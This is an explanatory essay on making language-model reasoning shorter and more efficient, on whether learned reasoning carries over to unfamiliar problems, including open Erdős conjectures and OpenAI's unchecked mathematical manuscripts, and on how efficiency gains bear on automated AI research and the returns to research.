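Removing 80% of the steps cut the tokens by 55.1% and kept 12 of the 17 points that the chain of thought had added. The differences are imprecise with so few questions, and some of the percentages aren't possible with AIME's 30 questions (74.1% matches 20 out of 27, and 62.1% matches 18 out of 29), so the researchers may have scored slightly different sets of questions.

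This experiment didn't save any computation, since the model had to write the full chain before the researchers could prune it. The steps they kept may also depend on the steps they deleted. For example, a model might work through a calculation in ten predictable steps and then use the result in an unpredictable eleventh. The eleventh step can be enough to find the answer, but the model might never have reached that step without the first ten.

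A fairer test is to train a model to write the shorter chains itself. Li, Zhong and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on pruned chains, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct, brief answers. On AIME 2024, its chains became 57% shorter and its accuracy fell from 63.3% to 57.1%. On MATH500, they became 34% shorter and accuracy fell from 88.2% to 85.0%.

The results depended heavily on the reward. When it counted only correct answers and a high proportion of skipped steps, the model produced many skip markers, but its answers became longer and its accuracy on MATH500 fell to 51%.

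### Rewarding shorter answers

VibeThinker-3B, the small model that rivals much larger ones in contest mathematics, went through a stage of training meant to shorten its reasoning. Xu and colleagues first trained the model for accuracy alone. They then changed the rewards so that, among correct attempts at the same problem, shorter ones earned more. For a correct attempt of length L, the new reward is

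1 + 0.2 × (s − average s) / (largest distance of any s from the average)

where s = 1/L and the average covers only the correct attempts. Wrong attempts still get 0.

Suppose a model solves a problem three times, using 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 tokens. The table multiplies s by 100,000 for readability, which doesn't affect the result. The scaled values average 11.67.

| Tokens | s × 100,000 | Distance from average | Change in reward | New reward |
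|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 20 | +8.33 | +0.20 | 1.20 |
| 10,000 | 10 | −1.67 | −0.04 | 0.96 |
| 20,000 | 5 | −6.67 | −0.16 | 0.84 |

The rule moves reward from long correct answers to short ones without changing the total. This helps because the training method compares each attempt with its group's average, which a penalty on every long answer would shift. A correct answer always receives at least 0.8, so a slow correct answer still scores higher than a quick wrong one. If only one attempt is correct, its reward doesn't change, so the rule doesn't push the model to shorten its answers to problems it can barely solve.

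One weakness is that the rule ignores how much the answers differ in length. Three correct answers of 9,990, 10,000 and 10,010 tokens would earn about 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, a wider spread than in the example above, even though their lengths are almost the same.

Feng and colleagues studied the effect of penalizing every long answer in the same way. During training, accuracy stayed high on easy problems but dropped sharply on hard ones. In one case, the model cut its reasoning from 258 tokens to 28, skipped essential steps and got the answer wrong.

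Their method, PACE, makes the penalty depend on how often the model solves the problem. If it succeeds on a fraction ρ of its attempts, an attempt's reward is

(1 if correct, otherwise 0) − (1 − cos(πρ/2)) × P

where P runs from 0 for the shortest attempt to 1 for the longest. When the model always solves the problem, the longest attempt loses a full point. At a success rate of one half, it loses 0.29, and at one quarter, only 0.08. PACE also protects the start of the reasoning. Early in training, the original model supplies up to the first 512 tokens of each attempt, and this opening shrinks to nothing over 100 training steps.

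Feng and colleagues applied PACE to two models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 and averaged the results over four mathematics tests. The 7-billion-parameter model's average token use fell from 7,431 to 3,293, while its accuracy rose from 68.9% to 69.5%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's token use fell from 7,392 to 3,944, and its accuracy rose from 53.2% to 57.3%. An existing method with a uniform penalty saved fewer tokens on the larger model and lowered its accuracy to 65.2%. PACE also shortened answers to science and programming questions by about a third without lowering accuracy, although the training used other problems.

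### Charging for information instead of length

A length penalty charges the same for every token, whether it contains a key deduction or a filler phrase. Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi (2026), in *Reasoning as Compression*, instead set the charge with a second language model, which sees the chain of thought but not the question. The reward is

(1 if correct, otherwise 0) − β × Σ −log Q(token)

where Q is the probability the second model gives to each token and β sets how heavy the charge is. The sum is proportional to the number of bits that arithmetic coding would need for the chain, so the method rewards models for reasoning that compresses well. If the second model gave every token the same probability, each token would cost the same and the formula would become an ordinary length penalty.

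The table shows average accuracy and length on five mathematics tests. The stronger setting uses a larger second model or, for DLER-7B, a higher β.

| Model | Before | Milder setting | Stronger setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 44.8%, 6,747 tokens | 46.3%, 5,101 tokens | 44.7%, 3,370 tokens |
| Nemotron-1.5B | 43.8%, 16,961 tokens | 46.1%, 15,737 tokens | 44.7%, 13,602 tokens |
| DLER-1.5B | 43.7%, 2,799 tokens | 45.0%, 2,621 tokens | 42.2%, 1,705 tokens |
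| DLER-7B | 54.4%, 2,468 tokens | 54.5%, 2,076 tokens | 52.9%, 1,640 tokens |

It's odd that this method and step entropy both work, because they seem to conflict. Li, Zhong and colleagues delete predictable steps, while Massoli and colleagues penalize surprising tokens more heavily. But step entropy measures the reasoning model's own uncertainty, while Massoli and colleagues measure surprise using a model that hasn't seen the question. A surprising token can also be worth its penalty if it helps to reach the right answer, and even a predictable token incurs some penalty. Still, neither measure can be a precise guide to which steps a model needs.

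### Is shorter reasoning better reasoning?

Several of these models became more accurate as their answers became shorter, but this may have happened for reasons other than better reasoning. PACE gave the models extra reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, which can raise accuracy by itself, and compared them with models that hadn't had it. The tests also limited answers to about 32,000 tokens, so a model that writes less is more likely to finish. Stopping sooner also gives a model fewer chances to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

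As a control, Massoli and colleagues trained the same models with an ordinary length penalty and compared versions that wrote about the same amount. The models trained with their method were 1.6 to 3.9 points more accurate. Both groups had extra training and shorter answers, so those factors can't easily explain the gap. It therefore matters which parts of the reasoning a model drops.

The DeepScaleR model's answers also had fewer signs of redundancy, with 7.5 per 1,000 tokens compared with 12.2 for the most accurate model trained on a length penalty. The researchers found that their method removed conversational filler, repeated checks and statements of the obvious. This is good evidence that models can learn to waste fewer words, but it doesn't show that they found shorter proofs or better strategies.

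Researchers have tested whether distillation adds new ability by giving models many tries at each problem, and the same method could help separate the two here. With up to 128 tries at AIME problems, the shortened models did at least as well as the originals. But this test limited each attempt to 8,000 tokens, and the original DeepScaleR averaged more than 9,000 on AIME 2024 under a higher limit. Some of its failures were probably unfinished answers, so the result doesn't settle the question.

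### Reasoning in internal states

A more radical approach lets a model reason without writing every word. The network represents each token as a long list of numbers, which can hold more information than a single word.

*SuperThoughts* (Xiong, Garg and colleagues, 2026) uses this to process tokens in pairs. A small added component merges two tokens into one list of numbers, which the main network reads in a single step. The main network then predicts the next token, and a second small component predicts the one after that. The model still produces a readable chain of thought, but in about half as many steps.

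When the models did this at every step, a 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 15 to 21 points of accuracy on three mathematics tests, and a 7-billion-parameter one lost 6 to 12. Xiong and colleagues therefore had the model generate one token at a time whenever its second prediction was uncertain. With a confidence threshold of 99.99%, the 7-billion-parameter model took 30–34% fewer steps and lost only 0.9 to 2.2 points. Across all their tests, they report a typical saving of 20–30%.

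The savings in time were smaller because the added components take time to run. In one test on the 7-billion-parameter model, a 33% reduction in steps made generation 26% faster. The original chains were only about 500 to 750 tokens long, so it's not clear how well the method would work on the much longer chains that reasoning models write for AIME.

Other methods replace the words entirely. Coconut, for example, feeds the network's last internal state back in as its next input. Advocates hope that such a state can hold several possible next steps, so the model can explore them in parallel instead of committing to one with each written word.

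Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, tested whether this happens in three kinds of model:

- They gave QwQ-32B blends of possible next tokens in place of single tokens, without retraining it. Most blends consisted almost entirely of one token, and replacing the blend with that token hardly changed the network's internal states. When the model did hesitate between tokens, the choice was usually between prepositions or punctuation marks.
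- They used Coconut to fine-tune four small pretrained models on logic puzzles that require a search through several connected facts. Removing the internal thoughts lowered accuracy by at most 1 point. The models had found a shortcut that gave them the answer directly from the question.
- They trained small networks from scratch on a simplified version of the puzzles. Here the internal thoughts were essential. A two-layer network scored 94.5% with them and 13.8% without, and its states did seem to represent several possible next steps.

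Networks can learn to follow several lines of thought at once, but pretraining on text seems to discourage this because it teaches a model to settle on a single next word. The pretrained models in this study were small or had no special training, so a better training method might work. The finding doesn't count against SuperThoughts, which doesn't rely on parallel search and produces definite tokens at every step.

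### How short can a chain of thought get?

Some calculations can't be shortened much because each step depends on the result of the one before. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of operations in sequence for each token it writes. If a problem takes 1,000 such operations and a network can do 20 of them per token, it needs at least 50 tokens. A deeper network could use fewer tokens, but each would take more computation.

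Repeated squaring is a good example. It means squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by a very large number, and doing the same to each result, a million times in all. Cryptographers know of no way to reach the final result much faster without knowing the factors of the large number. They build puzzles that take a set amount of time to solve by assuming that no such shortcut exists, but this is unproven. The example also doesn't give a minimum length for solving a contest problem, since nobody knows how many dependent steps such a problem requires.

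The SuperThoughts results are consistent with a trade-off between a model's size and the number of steps it needs. Both models lost accuracy when they had to handle two tokens in every step, but the larger one lost less, probably because it can do more in each step. If so, a small model may always need a longer chain than a large model does, even after training has removed the redundancy from both chains.

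How far reasoning can be shortened before accuracy falls depends on how many unnecessary tokens a model produces. In tests by Massoli and colleagues, DeepScaleR used half as many tokens with almost no loss of accuracy. The two DLER models, whose developers had already trained them to be brief, lost about 1.5 points of accuracy when their reasoning chains were shortened by a third or more. A method that pushed DeepScaleR towards a fixed target length cut its AIME 2024 answers from 9,331 tokens to 2,637, and accuracy fell from 38.2% to 24.4%.

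It also matters when training starts to favor short answers. Xu and colleagues found that cutting off long answers early in VibeThinker-3B's reinforcement learning damaged its ability to reason at length, and that allowing longer answers later didn't fully restore it. The same approach had helped their earlier 1.5-billion-parameter model, perhaps because more of that model's long reasoning was worthless. For VibeThinker-3B, they allowed up to 64,000 tokens from the start and rewarded brevity only after the model had learned to solve the problems.

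## Does the learned reasoning carry over to unfamiliar problems?

Most of the tests described so far are mathematics contests and programming problems, which resemble the problems models are trained on. A model could do well on them because it has learned general methods, or because it recognises familiar types of question. To tell the difference, researchers vary how much a test differs from the training data. They can reword a known problem, changing the names or numbers but keeping the method. They can move to a new domain, such as a game whose rules the model has never seen. Or they can set problems that no human has solved, so there is no solution to copy.

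The best models of 2026 can do a lot even in the hardest of these cases. It is less clear how much of that ability comes from compressing human text, and these models' results don't show that a small model could do the same.

### Which documents does a model rely on?

If a model reasons by recalling worked answers, those answers should be among the training documents that influence it most. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tested this on two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using 5 million documents sampled from their pretraining data. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and simple linear equations.

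The most direct way to measure a document's influence is to train the model again without it, which is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. The researchers estimated the effect instead:

influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L

Here ∇L measures how the loss on the document changes with the weights, and ∇f measures how the log-probability of the model's answer changes with them. H⁻¹ uses the curvature of the training loss to estimate how far the weights would move. A score of 1 means the document made the answer about 2.7 times as likely.

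For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to a factual question 55% of the time. They contained the answer to a reasoning question only twice, both times with the steps in separate documents. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The sample did contain the answer to at least one step for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but the documents with those answers weren't among the most influential.

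The influential documents for reasoning questions usually showed how to do something. For slope questions, they included a JavaScript function that divides the difference in y by the difference in x, and a multiple-choice question about the formula. Documents explaining the method were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, whatever the numbers were.

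This is what the compression argument predicts. But a document that helped the models calculate slopes generally did not help them with arithmetic. The models seem to have learned separate procedures for separate tasks, and the study found no sign of a more general reasoning method.

The sample also covers only a small part of the pretraining data. If the models relied on rare documents that the sample missed, the results would look much the same. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for arithmetic as simple as (7 − 4) × 7, and they note that the influential documents they found were clearly relevant. Their conclusion is reasonable for easy mathematics, which is all they tested.

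Experiments that control the training data support the same conclusion. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), pretraining transformers on sequences generated by explicit algorithms made them better at algorithmic tasks. Again the benefit was specific, and which skills improved depended on the kind of data.

### Do small changes to a problem matter?

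Ruis and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found models reason better about problems similar to common ones in their training data. A well-known example is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), in which researchers at Apple turned school mathematics problems into templates so they could change the names and numbers without changing the method. Every model did worse when the numbers changed. Adding one irrelevant clause lowered accuracy by up to 65%.

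Those models are now two years old, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones. Changing the numbers in a problem can also make the arithmetic harder, so a small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that a model had memorised the original. Adding an irrelevant clause doesn't change the arithmetic, so a model that gets the answer wrong because of the clause has probably matched the problem to a familiar pattern without working out which facts matter.

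Changing the rules is a harder test, because familiar habits then give wrong answers. In base 9, 27 + 35 is 63, but a model that relies on remembered decimal sums will tend to write 62. Wang, Tan and colleagues showed that networks can learn rules without familiar words by replacing every name in their knowledge graphs with a random number, although they tested each network only on the graph it had trained on. A stricter test would require the model to discover rules it has never seen.

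### Games with unknown rules

ARC-AGI-3 tests this with turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a solution. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs it, first tried the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve all of them.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two very different sets of scores for the same model on the semi-private games:

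| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so they still fit. The adapter runs were also cheaper, at $18,817 for the 99.9% score compared with $26,098 for the Standard harness's 62.7%.

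OpenAI had already seen a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose scores tripled when OpenAI enabled retained reasoning and condensed conversations, according to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that same harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an eightfold improvement.

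The Standard score is the right one for comparing models from different companies, but I think the adapter score is more informative about whether reasoning carries over. The games and their rules are the same in both harnesses, so Astra must have been able to work out nearly all of them. Most of its failures in the Standard harness probably came from losing track of its own work, whereas people playing the games could remember what they had just been thinking.

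Astra also learned from fairly little experience. With the adapter, at maximum effort, it took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the test came out, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in this way. The result weakens Sutskever's claim that models generalise dramatically worse than people, at least for learning a new game after enormous prior training.

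The model seems, from its notes, to have done this by reducing each game to a shorthand it devised. For example, the line "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" recorded changes to two coloured mechanisms in order. A few rules and coordinates could then replace a long series of screens. The rule for the addition table saved space in the same way.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and they respond the same way every time, unlike most real situations. Developers can also train a model on many similar games, which would make new ones less unfamiliar than intended.

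### Finding rules without human text

Older ARC puzzles show a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Two very small systems from 2025 solved some of these puzzles without learning from human text.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has about 76,000 parameters and no pretraining. It trains from scratch on each puzzle alone. Training minimizes the total description length of the grids, counting both the information in the network and the corrections needed where the network is wrong. This applies the minimum description length principle almost literally. CompressARC solved about 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the original version of the test.

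The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung, has about 7 million parameters. It trains on many ARC puzzles and altered copies of them, and it improves each answer by repeatedly passing it through the same small network. It solved about 45% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but 8% in the harder ARC-AGI-2. In the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2, the winning entry scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize.

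CompressARC is the better evidence about compression because it learns only from the puzzle it is solving. It shows that searching for a short description can find a rule from two or three examples, without training on human reasoning. The Tiny Recursive Model scores higher, but it needs training on similar puzzles and was not designed around compression.

Both systems still rely on human knowledge, though. People designed the puzzles around ideas that humans find natural, such as objects, symmetry and counting. Liao and Gu also built useful assumptions into CompressARC's network, including that a rule usually still works when colours are swapped. With those assumptions, the short descriptions the network can find tend to be the ones a person would want. A system trained without text also can't apply its skill to questions about law or chemistry. Human text may therefore matter less for a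 model's ability to find rules than for the range of subjects in which it can use that ability.

### Does training in mathematics help elsewhere?

Developers train models to reason mainly on mathematics and code. If that training produces general reasoning, it should also help with other subjects.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested this on more than 20 open models and found that the training method mattered most. Models trained with reinforcement learning also tended to improve outside mathematics, while those fine-tuned on written solutions often did not, whatever their size or design.

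Models from different developers differ in many ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one model on mathematics alone, some by imitation and some by reinforcement learning, and got the same result. Imitation greatly changed the network's internal states and the words it produced, especially on questions that needed little reasoning. Reinforcement learning changed both less.

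A likely reason is that reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, while imitation trains it to match someone else's writing at every token. If so, on-policy distillation, in which the student model also makes its own attempts, should carry over better to unfamiliar problems than copying a fixed set of solutions.

This complicates the case for distilling reasoning into small models. Copying a teacher model can give a student methods it would almost never have found itself, but the student may apply them only to problems like those in the examples. Reasoning learned through reinforcement learning seems to carry over more widely, but reinforcement learning improved DeepSeek's smaller models much less than distillation did. VibeThinker-3B was trained with both and was still far better at mathematics than at science.

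Some of the apparent transfer may come from better formatting rather than better reasoning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that short runs of reinforcement learning mostly taught models to format their answers properly. A model that learns to finish its answer and state it clearly will score higher on almost any test. Longer training also improved reasoning, but the gain was modest and much smaller than the gain from formatting.

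### Does reinforcement learning add new ability?

If a model only imitated human writing, it might never surpass the best human reasoning. Reinforcement learning offers a way past this limit because it rewards whatever works, including methods nobody has written down. But Yue, Chen and colleagues found that base models solved more problems than the same models after reinforcement learning when both had enough tries. If reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to use methods it already has, human text could still limit how well it reasons.

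The usual measure in this dispute is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Some newer results support Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examined 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The model without this training solved them in 23.5% of single attempts, and it solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning had therefore made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. But these problems are easy, and new ability would be more likely to show up on hard ones.

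*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey that sets out both sides, cites a more general argument by Davis and Recht that this kind of training has nothing to reinforce if the base model never produces a correct answer, because it never earns a reward. The logic is sound, but in practice a network gives almost every possible answer a tiny probability, so the limit depends on how many attempts the developer can run and how well the training problems lead up to the hard ones.

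Critics have replied with experiments. *ProRL* (2025), from Nvidia, trained a model for much longer than usual and reported that it solved some problems on which the base model failed however often it tried. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identified problems at the edge of a model's ability, gave it a teacher's guidance on them, and then applied reinforcement learning. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 in Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The approach is promising, but the models could have learned their new methods from the teacher, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone can expand a model's abilities.

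I find a third study the most informative, because it controls what the model knows beforehand. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), researchers taught a model simple operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for applying two in a row. The model learned to combine operations in ways it had not practised, including chains of more than two. Training on written solutions to the same problems did not have this effect.

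Combining known steps may also explain why the two sides get different results. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes the contribution of reinforcement learning as a few decisions that the base model would not make. Suppose that a solution depends on several unusual decisions, and that the base model makes each of them 10% of the time, while the trained model makes each 90% of the time. If the decisions are independent, the chances of success are as follows:

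| Unusual decisions needed | Base model, 1 try | Base model, 128 tries | Trained model, 1 try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 72% | 81% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 78 million | 35% |

With enough tries, the base model almost matches the trained model on the short problem, so training seems only to have made it more reliable there. But the trained model can also solve the long problem, which was practically impossible before, even though the training did the same thing in both cases. The model could have learned the necessary decisions on short problems, where it sometimes succeeded, and then used them on long ones.

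So I doubt the dispute has a single answer. Short training on easy problems mostly makes existing ability more reliable. But over a long enough chain of reasoning, greater reliability amounts to new ability. Yue and colleagues' result does not imply that human text sets a fixed limit on reasoning ability.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Unsolved mathematical problems are the most direct test of whether there is such a ceiling, because no human solution exists for a model to have compressed. Companies usually announce their models' successes and leave out the failures, which makes it hard to judge how capable the models are. Adamczewski and Bloom tried to correct for this in *FrontierMath Erdős* by choosing the problems in advance.

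Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website on the problems of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. From the 652 problems still open in August 2026, he picked 68 conjectures that he considered the most interesting and difficult. A human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, to prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The checking program accepted a proof only if it was valid and its statement matched the original exactly.

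A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two of Anthropic's Claude models solved none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra solved three more. It solved one of the five on all six attempts, using what appear to be three different arguments, and the cheapest of those runs cost $47. But 172 completed attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures all failed. The scores may understate Astra's mathematical ability, since a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean.

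The oldest of the five problems dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. Both {1, 2, 4, 8} and {3, 5, 6, 7} have this property, but the second set has a smaller largest number. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in a set of n must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier construction got the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra proved that it can be as small as you like, so the conjecture is false. The attempt doesn't count towards the benchmark score because it cost $405.

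These results show that a model trained on human text can reach conclusions that no human had reached, and Lean makes it very unlikely that the proofs are wrong. It is harder to determine whether the model can also go beyond human methods. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that solutions to open problems often recombine known ideas, and that even a famous problem may need only a small, overlooked change to an existing technique. Astra's disproof of the 1931 conjecture uses linear algebra, and Bloom calls another of Astra's arguments elementary. Experts have only begun to study how new the ideas are.

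Recombination would fit the other evidence in this section. Pretraining seems to supply many specific procedures, and reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine them in ways it has not seen. If so, human text limits the procedures a model starts with much more than it limits what the model can do by combining them. This is still a conjecture, and having a lot of computation matters too. The extra attempts brought the total cost to more than $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run.

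By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the new solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

### Results that nobody has fully checked

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. Comparing the number of families with the number of problems suggests a success rate of around 9%, but this estimate is very rough because a family can cover several problems and OpenAI published only the results it considered significant.

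About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The rest depend on ordinary review, which has already found mistakes. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

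How independently the model worked is also unclear. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until other people can use the model and repeat the results. The unchecked manuscripts are therefore weak evidence about what a model can do alone, though many will probably turn out to be right.

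A Lean proof can be valid even if the argument it was meant to translate is wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked Astra to translate into Lean a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The theorem is true, but the proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². Astra returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean's check did not test the argument the researchers had submitted.

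Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's most famous result, a proof from September 2026 that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids can break down in finite time. At one point, the paper controls a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and so proves something weaker. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but say the written proof, which people would have to learn from, still needs the usual review.

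The origin of that proof is also in dispute. Infobae reports that two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, which the company denies. Checking the proof in Lean can't settle this, because it only shows whether the proof is correct. If the main ideas came from people, the proof would be a much weaker example of a model going beyond human knowledge.

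OpenAI's claim about Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies particle physics, is even harder to assess. The company says its model has proved that the theory exists in the mathematical sense, which is part of another famous prize problem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Until other experts can read the proof, the claim adds almost no evidence.

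Research also involves finding the right question. Adamczewski and Bloom note that this is the harder part of much of mathematics, and their benchmark does not test it. Some of the questions in OpenAI's October release were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians suspect the model came up with them rather than anyone at the company. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked about this.

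## What would more efficient reasoning imply for the growth of AI capability?

If models need less hardware to reason, AI capability can grow faster than the supply of chips. Developers can use the freed hardware to run more copies of a model or to train a stronger one. AI systems doing AI research might also use each gain to produce a larger one, but this is much less certain, and a rough calculation from September 2026 suggests that they don't yet. More efficient reasoning also spreads to more developers, including some that current regulations would not cover.

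### More copies or a stronger model

Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If the algorithms become ten times as efficient, a developer with the same chips has ten times as much effective compute.

That can pay for a huge number of copies, because training a model takes far more computation than running it. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Hardware that could do this in 90 days could then run about 400,000 copies, each writing ten words a second. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) similarly estimates that the hardware used to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies. If a model with a tenth of the parameters reasoned equally well, the same hardware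 could run 4 million. (Memory limits would lower both figures in practice.)

A copy may do less work than a human researcher, though. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, notes that the first systems able to automate AI research might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. At 1,000 seconds to one, 400,000 copies would do the work of 400 experts. Halving the length of the chain of thought would raise that to 800, so token efficiency matters as well as parameter efficiency.

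Extra copies also help only with problems that one copy has some chance of solving. For harder problems, the developer needs a stronger model.

It is hard to predict how much stronger a tenfold efficiency gain would make a model. If each of Chinchilla's parameters counted for ten, the Chinchilla formula implies that its loss would fall only from 1.94 to 1.89, because most of the loss that better training could remove comes from limited data. Benchmarks suggest a larger effect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, rises by 6.5 points each time training compute grows 2.7-fold, or about 15 points for a tenfold increase. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025.

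Some efficiency gains only make existing capability cheaper. Training a small model for longer reduces running costs but doesn't improve the most capable models, and distillation requires a teacher model that already has the ability. Better data and algorithms can also improve the largest models, if they work equally well at that scale.

Shorter reasoning reduces the compute needed for answers a model can already produce, and it lets the model fit more useful steps into a chain of thought of a given length. Reinforcement learning also takes less compute, because a model in training has to generate a great many attempts. A developer could use the saved compute to train a leading model on more problems.

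### When does each gain lead to a bigger one?

Suppose AI systems take over all the work of improving AI software, which here means everything except hardware. More efficient software lets the same chips run more of these AI researchers, and they can improve the software further. But improvements get harder to find, since researchers tend to make the easy ones first. Progress speeds up if the number of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

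Forethought illustrates this with a simple model that measures progress in research papers. It starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. The AI researchers come to need less compute to run but never become smarter, which is the kind of gain that more efficient reasoning would bring. The table extends Forethought's two cases by one doubling.

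| AI researchers | Papers needed, case A | Months taken | Papers needed, case B | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

In case A, each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last, but the workforce only doubles each time, so progress slows. In case B, each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, and progress accelerates. Taken literally, case B reaches infinite efficiency after eight months, so the model must break down before then.

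The general condition depends on a number, r, that measures the returns to research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is above 1, progress accelerates with no extra hardware. If r is below 1, it slows. Each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. In case A, r is about 0.63, and in case B it is about 1.7.

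Software progress can be fast for a while even if it eventually slows. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software becomes about 32 times as efficient in 300 days. Forethought considers this roughly comparable to the current yearly growth in AI capacity from better software, better chips and higher spending combined.

### What are the returns to research?

Forethought estimates r from past progress, using the number of human researchers in a field to measure research effort. Its central estimate for training image recognition systems is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates in other areas range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Preliminary work on language models suggested a value at least as high as the one for image recognition.

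The report then raises its estimate to between 1 and 4, because some kinds of improvement multiply each other and because efficiency figures understate the value of new capabilities. Both adjustments are judgements, and each could be as large as a factor of two.

But computing power grew throughout the period these estimates cover, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from having more chips for experiments. Forethought therefore lowers its estimate to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware. That range is consistent with either a slowdown or an explosion.

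### Is AI research already accelerating itself?

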